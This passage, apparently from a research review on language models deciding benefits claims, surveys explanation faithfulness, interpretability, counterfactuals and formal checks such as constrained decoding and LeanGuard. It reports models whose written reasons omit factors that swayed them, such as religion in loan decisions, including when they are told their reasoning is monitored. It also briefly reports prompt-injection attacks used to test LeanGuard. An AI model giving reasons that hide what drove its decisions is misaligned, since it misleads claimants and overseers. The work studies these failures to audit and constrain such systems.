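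When an answer followed the user's preference, the reasoning of all 15 models was less likely to record a decision to do so if the signs of that preference had come through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning was also less likely to record the decision when the signs appeared in raw material rather than in summaries. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record the decision more often. A claims model also has to draw inferences from letters and emails that other software has retrieved, although deciding a claim is different from adapting an answer to a user.

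Researchers have also found unmentioned influences on models' decisions about individuals. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They had a language model read a few applications and suggest factors that might influence the decisions, rather than choosing the factors themselves. Another model wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers reported a factor if the tested model significantly favored one version and its reasoning cited the factor in no more than 30% of the pairs where its decision differed between versions.

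In one example, two versions of a loan application differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, and its stated reason was that the applicant's debts were too high for their income. It approved the other, and its stated reason was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

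Models often cited the factors that influenced them, and Arcuschin and colleagues dropped those factors from their list. Their method also misses any factor that helps some applicants and hurts an equal number of others. The effects of writing style nearly balanced in this way in Priest's test of consumer complaints. But the method requires no access to the model's internals, so an agency could use it on a rented model whose written reasoning it can read.

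### What stated reasons are still worth

The planted-cue test can show that an explanation left something out, but not that it is complete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test will become less informative as stronger models stop following crude cues. They propose measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

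In their experiment, a second model saw one case and the first model's answer, and predicted the first model's answer to a slightly different case. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the explanation has removed 4 of 20 errors, a gain of 20%. Explanations from all 18 models tested helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

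However, 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and said its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

These results show that stated reasons have some value. But an explanation can help people predict most of a model's decisions and still omit a forbidden factor that changes a few. Explanations may also make readers too confident, including officials who read a letter that gives misleading reasons. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people who saw explanations predicted the model's behavior better and also felt surer of their predictions.

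Another kind of experiment tests whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. Young reports that the effect of these changes on the answer varied substantially from task to task. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared a model's reasoning in cases where it gave opposite answers to the same question. For every model but GPT-4o, the reasoning stayed very similar and only the final step changed.

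*CRoS* (2026) presents a training method that may help, because it makes models more likely to mention a planted cue. In one example, seven versions of a model switched from a correct answer to a planted one, and only two, including the one trained with the new method, mentioned the cue. A model that learns to mention planted cues might still not mention that a surname or an illness in a claim file affected its answer, so an agency would have to test for those separately.

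### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look for causes that the text omits. The most detailed method so far produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led to one output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

A model's individual components usually serve many unrelated functions, so the researchers first trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute has 30 million components called features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, software then computed a graph of which active features contributed to the output and to one another. The researchers labeled the features by reading texts that activated them, and grouped similar ones by hand. Finally, they suppressed a group in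 the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

For instance, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the output changed with it.

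Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly. The method also takes as given which earlier parts of the text the model draws on at each step, without explaining why. But an auditor in a benefits case may want to know why the model drew on the employer's reply and not on the worker's pay slips.

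The work is also laborious. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ADAG* that all earlier work of this kind relied on people to interpret each feature by inspecting examples. They automated the descriptions and recovered sensible graphs for several known cases. Long prompts are another obstacle. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traced a small Google model, skipped any prompt longer than 550 characters, or roughly 90 words, and a three-page letter about unpaid overtime is many times longer than that.

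Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to reduce the work by tracing only a few important tokens in each sentence of the reasoning. Their software compares the internal steps with the written ones and gives a high score where they differ. It detected unfaithful reasoning better than earlier methods on four sets of test problems. An auditor could use the scores to identify which letters to distrust, but not to find the real reason for a decision.

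A probe is a simpler tool, a small program that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity, such as which answer the model is heading toward. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues (2026) used probes to show that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it. A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. The information it reads may play no part in the answer, so researchers still have to change the internal activity and see whether the answer changes.

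Both methods require the model's weights, and an attribution graph also requires a substitute trained for that model. An agency that rents a model would have to ask the vendor to do the analysis.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and change future ones. The EU's highest court has since accepted that such an explanation can satisfy the right to an explanation.

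Let *f*(*x*) be the decision on a file *x*. The ideal counterfactual is the file *x*′ closest to *x* for which *f*(*x*′) differs from *f*(*x*). This is easy to find for an earnings test written in code. If a worker earned $2,300 and the minimum is $2,500, the agency can tell her that earning $2,500 would change the test's result. That statement is exact, and anyone can check it against the code.

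In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models what change to a case would reverse the model's own decision. They used cases with only two to four facts so that they could work out the right answer. Without further instructions, the models almost always proposed a change that reversed their decision, but it was usually far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house the data allowed in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models tended to propose too small a change. On an income-prediction task, only 36% of these proposals reversed the decision.

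An unemployment claimant could therefore be told that she would have won if her employer had admitted every missed payment in writing, which is true but useless to her. Or she could be told, wrongly, that one more pay slip would have been enough, then spend a week finding it and lose again.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on simple text classification in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. With each doubling in model size, the share of proposed changes that reversed the model's decision rose by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers asked the models to identify the key evidence before proposing a change, the proposals looked more like the reasons people give but were less likely to reverse the decision. An agency that adjusted its prompts until the explanations sounded sensible could make them less accurate.

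Instability causes a more basic problem, because *f*(*x*) is then no longer a single decision. In the earlier example, proof of three missed payments cut denials of the overtime claim from 45% to 30% of runs. An auditor would need about 160 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Even then, the auditor could say only that the proof lowers the worker's chance of denial, not that it would have changed the result.

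The counterfactuals that change the input least are the least reliable. When Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded one task 50 times, a Llama model's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the point where the decision changes. The closest counterfactual lies just past that point by definition, so it falls inside the band.

An explanation can also stop being valid when the model changes. *ElliCE* (2026) examines whether counterfactual advice, such as "increase your income by $5000", would still work after an institution retrained or replaced its model. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) measured this on small conventional classifiers. Retraining a classifier from a different random starting point changed only 4.6% of its predictions on average, but on a breast cancer dataset it invalidated half of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method.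 Counterfactuals from one alternative method nearly always remained valid, but they required larger changes to the inputs. The same concern applies to language models, since an agency may replace one between a decision and an appeal, although the percentages may be very different.

A true counterfactual can also be selective. Suppose that either proof of three missed payments or the deletion of a sentence about the worker's trade union would have reversed the decision. If the agency told her only about the payments, its explanation would be true but would hide the reason she most needs to know.

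### Three explanations of one denial

Suppose the model denies the overtime claim, and the stated reason in the letter is that the worker has not shown that her employer owed her the money. The file also contains a note by an official who looked at the claim earlier and thought it was weak.

The auditor can remove the note, leave everything else unchanged and run both versions a few hundred times. If denials drop from 45% to 30% and the letters rarely mention the note, the stated reason is incomplete. It may still be partly true, which the auditor can test by also running a version that includes proof of the debt.

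If the agency has the model's weights, a researcher could look for the internal causes of a denial by starting from the word "without" in "without good cause" and tracing which features led to it. The claimant's file is probably too long for current tools. The researcher could cut it to a few sentences, but the model might decide the shorter file differently or for other reasons. A probe trained on other claims could handle more text, and might show that the model was already heading for a denial before it wrote the first reason. That would cast doubt on the reasons in the letter without identifying what caused the denial.

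In a counterfactual test, the auditor can add proof of three missed payments and compare the rates of denial with and without it. This result is the most useful one for the worker because it shows how she could improve her chances, for example by looking for old bank statements before her appeal. It doesn't show whether the official's note had already hurt her chances.

When a model is rented, auditors can only run experiments that change the case file and run the model again. These experiments also answer their question most directly, as long as someone has thought of the right thing to change.

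### Pasquale and Malgieri's objection to generated reasons

Some legal scholars think no amount of testing would make generated reasons acceptable. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, consider a system that scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of successful past claims. Nobody can explain such a score in ordinary terms, so the agency might justify it by having a language model write an opinion in the style of past decisions.

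Pasquale and Malgieri argue that administrative law requires an agency to identify the grounds on which it acted. A language model predicts words and, in their view, does not understand the claim or apply the law to it, so its opinion is constructed to fit the result. Even if developers could fix the fabrications and bias in such text, they would still object that it is disconnected from the real basis of the decision, a defect they believe cannot be overcome. Such letters would create "a veneer of transparency without substance".

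They also argue that writing reasons is part of deciding. A judge who starts from a snap judgment may change their mind when they have to work through the statute to defend it. If a program drafts a good defense for them, they may never come to doubt that first judgment.

Pasquale and Malgieri would let agencies use automated scores to grant urgent claims without written reasons. Of about a million US disability claims in one year, 36% succeeded at the first decision and 59% eventually, so more than 200,000 people waited for money they were due. But Pasquale and Malgieri would never let agencies use automation to deny a claim that is at least minimally plausible.

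Their argument is strongest for the system they describe, in which one program decides and another writes the reasons afterward. It is weaker when a single model writes its reasons before its conclusion, because the model then uses those reasons as input when it produces the conclusion. The experiments above also contradict the idea that generated reasons have no connection to the decision, since the reasons help predict the model's behavior. The Dallas example is evidence that predicting the next word can involve real intermediate steps. Part of the objection still stands, because the connection is unreliable and the reader of a single letter can't tell whether it holds.

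### The reply that courts review reasons, not minds

Defenders of generated reasons can reply that the law does not require this connection of people. American courts normally review the reasons an official gave and do not investigate how the official reached them. Human reasons can also be incomplete. In Posner and Saran's comparison, the judges' written reasons never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have swayed them. The law professor Eugene Volokh went further in 2019 with a test that, as Pasquale and Malgieri describe it, would let courts use a program's opinions if they were indistinguishable from those of expert human judges.

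The reply works well when a reviewer can check the stated reason and the law makes that reason decisive. If the letter denies a claim because the worker earned $2,300 and the minimum is $2,500, the reviewer needs only the wage record and the statute. If they confirm the reason, the law required the denial, whatever else influenced the model. Some disputes about good cause are nearly as simple. Under California's guide, one late payment is not enough, so if the worker gives no other ground for quitting, the reviewer can confirm the denial without knowing anything about the model.

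The reply fails when the file would support either result. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan example, a model can present the same debts as disqualifying in one letter and acceptable in another, and each letter looks reasonable by itself. If the overtime claim is equally close, a court that asks only whether the reasons are adequate could uphold either a denial or a grant, without being able to tell that the official's note, or chance, had decided the outcome. Volokh's test has the same weakness, because a well-written opinion for the wrong side would pass.

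Checking the letter also does little to catch omissions, such as an email in which the employer promised to pay. A reviewer who starts from the letter may miss an omission that reading the whole file might reveal. In the EU, the right to an explanation covers the procedure "actually applied", so a sound reason that the system did not use would not satisfy it.

Language models also weaken older safeguards. American courts reject reasons that government lawyers invent after a decision, partly because late reasons are easier to tailor to the result. A language model can produce tailored reasons at the moment of decision, so the timing no longer helps to distinguish them from genuine ones. If a court sends a case back because the reasons were inadequate, the agency can use a model to generate better ones for the same result in seconds.

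A model is easier to check than an official in one respect, because an auditor can have the model decide a file again with the earlier note removed, while an official can't forget having read it. An agency that wants to rely on generated reasons in close cases could therefore test which facts change the model's decisions and give a reviewing court the results along with the letter. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) similarly recommends against treating written reasoning as an explanation without such checks.

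In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) instead proposes changing the system so that less of its reasoning has to be reconstructed afterward. Experts would first build a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows the relevant facts and how they affect one another, with explicit probabilities. The language model would only turn the case file into values for the network and put the network's result into words. A claimant could then challenge a particular step, such as how much weight the network gives to a missing pay slip. Leonelli illustrates the design with benefit eligibility but acknowledges that translating ordinary language into the network's variables remains unsolved.

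## Formal guarantees: what a hard constraint can and cannot prove

An agency can use a hard constraint to make a model's output obey a rule without knowing why the model produced that output. A hard constraint is a condition that ordinary software enforces, so that no accepted output can break it. The software can enforce the condition while the model writes, after it finishes, or just before the output changes the agency's records.

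Putting a rule in a model's prompt does not make it a hard constraint. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) translated accounting and securities rules into formal logic and added them to the prompt of a model that answers financial questions. This raised the share of correct answers by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%, but no software stopped the model from breaking the rules.

### Blocking tokens while the model writes

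Constrained decoding enforces a format by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it. The format takes the form of a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are allowed. Suppose a claims model has to fill in a field for good cause, and the grammar allows only "yes" or "no":

1. The model computes a probability for every token, say .40 for "yes", .30 for "no", .20 for "unclear" and .10 for everything else.
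2. A parser, a program that tracks how far the output has got in the grammar, works out which tokens can still lead to a complete valid output. Here these are "yes" and "no".
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, .70, so that they add up to one again. "Yes" now has .57 and "no" .43.
5. The software picks a token, the parser moves on, and the loop starts again.

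If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and *S* is the sum of *p* over all allowed tokens, the new probability is:

*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *S* if *t* is allowed, and 0 if it is not

Every output the model completes this way fits the grammar. But in this example the model also gave "unclear" a probability of .20, which an auditor can't see from the finished form.

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that a parser reads whole symbols of the grammar, while a language model's tokens may cover part of a symbol or several at once. Most of the complexity in constrained decoding software comes from matching tokens to symbols.

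### How blocking distorts the answer

The parser checks only whether a token can lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. This omission can change the decision. Suppose the output must begin with "deny" or "grant" and then cite a ground from the agency's list. The model gives "deny" the higher probability, but after that word it would usually explain the denial in free text, which the format does not allow.

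| | Deny | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first word | .60 | .40 |
| Chance that the model then cites a listed ground | .10 | .90 |
| Probability of a valid output (the two multiplied) | .06 | .36 |
| Share of all valid outputs | 14% | 86% |
| Share when software blocks token by token | 60% | 40% |

Either first word can lead to a valid output, so the software blocks neither, and the model writes "deny" 60% of the time. After "deny", the software blocks the explanation the model would probably have written and forces it to cite a listed ground. If the model had written freely and the agency had kept only the valid outputs, 14% of those outputs would have been denials.

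The 14% may not be closer to the right legal answer. Perhaps the model rarely cites a listed ground because none fits the claim, or because the agency worded its list badly. Either way, the letter cites a ground the model would probably not have given, which is a problem for anyone who wants the letter to state the real reasons.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A format allows 17 strings of five digits: 00000, and every string of zeros and ones that starts with 1. A model that assigns every string the same probability should write 00000 one time in 17. With blocking, it does so half the time, because it is equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and 00000 is the only allowed string that starts with 0.

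They also measured the distortion in a small Mistral model that wrote logical formulas in 14 formats. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With ordinary blocking, it ranged from 0.006 to 0.522, so the distortion was almost absent in some formats and substantial in others. An agency would have to measure the distortion for its own forms.

The simplest correction is to let the model write freely, discard invalid outputs and try again. This preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs. In the example above it would take 2.4 attempts on average, but the number of attempts has no upper limit, and a strict format could take thousands.

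Other methods try to avoid this waste. ASAp, for example, remembers dead ends and steers later attempts away from them. In Özgü and colleagues' tests, it took 16.6 seconds per formula, compared with 3.0 for ordinary blocking, and on a full grammar for database queries it took about 84 minutes to produce one output. With a limit of 100 attempts per format, it was also less accurate than ordinary blocking in 11 of the 14 formats.

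Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, trains a small program on 1,000 unconstrained outputs to estimate the chance that each token will lead to a valid ending, then multiplies the token's probability by that estimate. With perfect estimates, "deny" would get .60 × .10 and "grant" .40 × .90, which gives the correct shares of 14% and 86%. The faster of SHIM's two full versions matched or beat ordinary blocking in 12 of the 14 formats and took 2.5 seconds. On one of four database queries, ordinary blocking did better. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead retrains the model by rewarding it for good complete outputs written under the constraint. An agency that rents a model usually cannot use either method, because it cannot change the vendor's probabilities or weights.

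### Does blocking make answers less accurate?

Measurements of the effect on accuracy seem to conflict. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models with and without enforcement of JSON, a common format made of named fields and values. Enforcement reduced accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, though the last estimate is noisy. Asking for JSON without enforcing it had a smaller effect, ranging from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.4.

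In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found large losses in accuracy in very small models. On simple puzzles, enforcing a format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a separate test, a model turned meeting requests into calendar entries. All its entries were valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the mistakes were in the length of the meeting. For example, the model produced a valid 180-minute entry for a 30-minute request.

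However, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proved that blocking cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without constraints, and let *Z* be the product of the sums *S* at each step of writing that answer. With blocking, the probability becomes *P*/*Z*, which is at least *P* because *Z* is at most 1.

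The proof assumes that the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning are the same in both cases, that an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong, and that the format allows the correct answer. If the correct answer about good cause is "unclear" but the form accepts only "yes" or "no", the last assumption fails and blocking makes the correct answer impossible.

The proof holds even with the distortion described above. Suppose each decision has only one valid ending. Blocking raises the probability of "grant" from 36% to 40% and of "deny" from 6% to 60%, because it turns unusable outputs into usable ones. The correct decision therefore becomes more likely, whichever it is. But an agency that discarded invalid outputs and tried again would get "grant" 86% of the time, rather than 40%, so whether blocking helps depends on what the agency would otherwise do.

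Nguyen and colleagues also compared results with and without blocking invalid tokens, using the same prompt and format for both. On a letter puzzle, blocking improved all six Qwen models by 2.8 to 5.8 points. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats. Such differences may well explain Ray's calendar result. If every entry was already valid without enforcement, blocking should have changed very little, so something else probably differed, such as the order of the fields. An agency that turns on a vendor's enforcement feature gets all these changes together, so it should compare accuracy on its own claims with and without the feature. Ray advises letting the model reason freely and enforcing the format only when it states its answer.

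### Checking the finished output

Schema validation checks a finished output against a schema, a written description of the fields the output must contain and the type and allowed range of each value. If a claims model enters a word where the earnings should be, or a ground that isn't on the list, the software rejects the output and runs the model again or sends the claim to an official. Because rejections leave evidence, an auditor can look for claims that failed several times. Token-by-token blocking would have hidden those failures.

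A schema can't catch a wrong value that looks plausible. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models can produce valid JSON, but the highest share of correct values was only 83.0% for text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. This matters to a benefits office, where much of the evidence may be scanned letters and recorded interviews. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) found more apparent errors in valid outputs when models extracted information or answered compliance questions than when they wrote summaries. It recommends reporting validity and correctness separately.

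Software can also compare the output with the source file. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes such a system for reports on damaged medical devices. It compares dates, numbers and identifiers exactly, treating 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. For ordinary sentences, it uses a language-processing model to measure how close their meaning is to something in the source. The system detected over 83% of unsupported dates, numbers and identifiers, and 72% of invented statements. The second check only estimates whether the source supports a sentence, and even the exact comparison missed some errors.

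### Testing an answer against formalized rules

A logical solver can check whether a conclusion follows from facts and rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks that does this for text written by language models. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, most of whom work at Amazon, describe how it works:

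1. A language model translates a policy document into logical rules, and people can review and correct them.
2. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. If the translations do not all agree, the product reports that the text is ambiguous.
4. If they agree, the solver tests the conclusion against the rules.

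Suppose the rules for the overtime claim are that a worker who quit qualifies if she earned at least $2,500 and had good cause, and not otherwise. The solver could return these results:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | She earned $2,300, so she does not qualify |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | She earned $2,300, so she qualifies |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | She earned $3,100, so she qualifies |
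| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | She qualifies for benefit but earned $2,300 |

The third result is useful because language models often overlook missing conditions. In An and colleagues' main example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season. The fee comes to $35.75 after a discount, a processing charge and tax, so a chatbot answers that the money is not enough. Two Claude models accepted that answer, but the solver did not, because the visitor could buy $15 of park credit for $9 and get in for $35.34.

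The rules the solver used also give an auditor a checkable explanation of why the conclusion follows from the premises. But the model may not have relied on those rules when it wrote its answer, so its stated reasons may not be the real ones.

An agency can also undermine the check by using it to improve answers. The product can send its results back to the chatbot, which revises its answer for another check. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of this raised the share of answers rated Valid from 9% to 46%. A chatbot can make a doubtful conclusion valid by adding a premise. That is harmless in an answer such as "you qualify if you had good cause", but a model that adds "the claimant had no good cause" to a denial letter has made up a finding.

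### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The company repeated the figure in June 2026, in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The 2025 announcement does not define it, but it probably corresponds to a measure that An and colleagues call soundness:

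soundness = 1 − (wrong answers rated Valid / all answers checked)

Both figures come from the vendor. An and colleagues tested the product on questions about British public policies, such as how to apply for a visitor visa, which they adapted from *ConditionalQA* (2021). In 1,689 decisions, the product rated a wrong answer Valid 10 times, a soundness of 99.4%.

On the same test, it recognized only 169 of 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%, and 42.4% of all its decisions were right. A checker that never rated anything Valid would have had a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention. They chose it because companies with chatbots want to know how likely the checker is to wrongly approve any given request, and they treat an unapproved answer as one to revise or send for human review.

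An auditor more often needs to know how far to trust an answer the product has approved. The product rated 179 answers Valid, and 10 of those, about one in 18, were wrong. That is a good result for rules nobody had corrected by hand, but it makes an approved answer much less reliable than "99%" suggests. The wrong answers in the test were also artificial. An and colleagues made most of them by removing or reversing conditions, and real mistakes may be harder to detect.

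In a small test with an airline's refund policy, human reviewers spent several hours correcting the rules, which raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and the share of correct answers recognized from 25.0% to 45.5%. The reviewers also had to settle what the policy meant, such as whether a passenger whose flight was five hours late could get a refund after taking it.

The solver is reliable, so most of the risk is in the translation before it. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, point out that if a sentence is mistranslated, the solver will reach a wrong conclusion even though its reasoning is valid. They use a hand-built English grammar to work out every logical reading of a sentence, and accept a model's translation only if it matches one of them. "Every student read a book", for example, has two readings, because the students may or may not have read the same book. On standard reasoning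 tests, the solver's answers were always right when the system had accepted the translations. The system abstains when it can't fully analyze a sentence, which would probably happen often with claimants' letters.

A correct translation can still leave things out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of an answer saying that a student may hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The product might rate this answer Valid if the rules mention a doctor's note but have no variable for whether it is genuine. According to the guide, the product reports its findings but does not block anything. It becomes a hard constraint only if the agency writes software that blocks any answer without a Valid rating.

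### Checking before anything takes effect

Some language models can take actions through other software, such as changing a record or issuing a payment. A check on such a model has to run before the model acts, because a later check may come too late.

Mandl and colleagues, whose idea of letting a model's output vary without effect until it passes a fixed check came up in connection with replay, call this design a "Deterministic Envelope". If *y* is a result, π(*y*) is the list of its properties that matter to later steps, and *C* is the set of conditions, the rule is:

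accept *y* if and only if π(*y*) satisfies *C*

The agency must fix both π and *C* before the model starts, and the model must not be able to change them. The conditions can include schemas, tests, coded rules and a person's approval.

Mandl and colleagues have not tested the design, but they cite measurements by Dhage, who ran models repeatedly on regulated tasks. Checking only the final output had mixed effects on whether the runs agreed. When software also checked the model's plan against a schema before the model could use any tools, most setups became fully repeatable.

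Their advice depends on how easily someone can check a result and undo its effects. They recommend human approval, or no language model at all, where a result is hard to check and its effects are irreversible. A denial for lack of good cause is hard to check. A claimant can appeal, but she may miss her rent before the appeal is decided, so an agency should hesitate to treat the denial as reversible.

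LeanGuard, which Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe, is a working system of this kind. It checks every action that a model proposes against rules written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether the model has looked up a customer's order before changing it. LeanGuard allows an action only if all of these are true:

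- At least one rule permits the action.
- Every requirement that applies is met.
- No prohibition applies.
- Every check ran without an error, so that missing data leads to a refusal.

A claims office might require that, before a denial is recorded, the model has opened the employer's reply and an official has approved that particular denial. The approval would have to come from the agency's own system, so a sentence in a letter such as "the supervisor has approved this" would not count.

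Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows an action only when it satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. They then tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The models carried out at least 33 prohibited actions without LeanGuard and none with it. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard gave the model a reason for refusing an action, a difference that could be due to chance, and to 68.9% when it gave no reason.

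Another test subjected LeanGuard to attacks, including instructions hidden in documents. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Completion fell mainly because the researchers had allowed the models to read records but not change them, so the low overall success rate of attacks is partly due to the system refusing nearly everything. For a phone company, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

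LeanGuard checks a model's actions but not the text it writes. Attacks that aimed to put harmful content in the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41.0% without LeanGuard. LeanGuard could stop a claims model from sending a letter without approval, but it could not check whether the reasons in the letter were sound.

Sankar and colleagues also had software search for a similar, permitted action when LeanGuard refused one. The software found an alternative, such as sending a refund to the original payment method, for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong detail. A benefits agency should be wary of this feature. If LeanGuard refused a denial because the cited ground did not apply, the nearest permitted action might be a denial on another ground.

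### The exact form of each guarantee

These guarantees are conditional. The software proves that an output satisfies a written specification given the facts supplied to it, but not that the specification matches the law or that the facts are true.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Every completed output fits the grammar | The grammar allows the right answer |
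| Schema validation | Every accepted output has the required fields, with values of the right type and range | The values are true |
| Solver-based checks | A conclusion rated Valid follows from the translated premises and rules | The translations are faithful and the premises are true |
| Deterministic Envelope | No result takes effect unless it meets the conditions set in advance | The conditions cover everything that matters |
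| LeanGuard | No action runs unless the formal rules allow it on the recorded evidence | The rules are complete, the evidence is true and no action bypasses the check |

Turning a statute into a correct specification is difficult, and even with a perfect specification, the agency would still depend on the facts.

### A wrong denial that passes every check

Suppose the worker who quit over unpaid overtime writes that her employer "shorted me in March and then on both April paychecks", and that her pay slips confirm it. The agency has coded California's rule that repeated failure to pay is good cause and a single late payment is not. The model misreads the sentence and records one missed payment instead of three.

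| Field | The model's output | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $3,100 | $3,100 |
| Employer owed the wages | Yes | Yes |
| Missed payments | 1 | 3 |
| Employer willfully refused to pay | No | No |
| Good cause | No | Yes |
| Decision | Deny | Grant |

The output fits the grammar, and every value has the right type and a plausible size. A solver would rate the denial Valid, because a worker with one missed payment and no other ground does not have good cause under the coded rule. A system like LeanGuard would allow the denial if the model had opened the right documents and an official had approved it. She would lose a benefit she was entitled to even though every check had worked as designed.

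Comparing the output with the source would catch a miscopied figure, such as the wrong earnings, but the letter doesn't state the number of missed payments. The model has to work it out from a sentence, and software would have to interpret that sentence too to check the count reliably. The agency could instead require the model to list each missed payment with its date and quote the words that mention it. A checker could then confirm that the quoted words are in the letter, though it might not detect a payment the model left out.

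The checks may even make the mistake harder to find. An official who sees that a denial has passed a logical proof may be less likely to reread the letter, even though the proof doesn't check whether the model read it correctly.

### Two opposite decisions that both pass

Hard constraints also do not guarantee that a model reaches the same decision twice. Mandl and colleagues give the example of a model that has to write code to reject invalid bank account numbers. The requirements do not mention lowercase letters. One version of the code accepts them and another rejects them, and both pass every test.

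The same can happen with the overtime claim even if the model reads every fact correctly. Suppose now that the employer missed two payments five months apart and made up one of them a week later. The coded rule requires the employer to have failed "repeatedly" to pay, without defining the word, so the model has to fill in a field called "repeated failure". If it enters "yes" on one run and "no" on another, the rule grants the claim the first time and denies it the second. Each decision follows from the rule and the model's own entry, so a solver would rate both Valid.

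If the model enters "no" on 45 of every 100 runs, the agency will deny the claim on those 45 runs, each time with a valid proof. The constraint has moved the instability from the decision to a field that feeds into it. This helps an auditor, who can now run the claim many times and see exactly which entry changes.

The agency could remove the instability by defining "repeatedly" as at least two missed payments in six months. Only one decision would then pass once the dates were established. But the agency would be making a choice that the original rule left to the person judging each case, and the definition would apply to every worker, including those whose circumstances its author never considered. Where the law requires an official to weigh all the circumstances, the agency might not be allowed to make that choice in advance. It can then use hard constraints for the parts of the claim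 that have fixed answers, such as the earnings test, and leave "repeatedly" to an official.

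## Benchmarks of dividing the work: the model reads, coded rules decide

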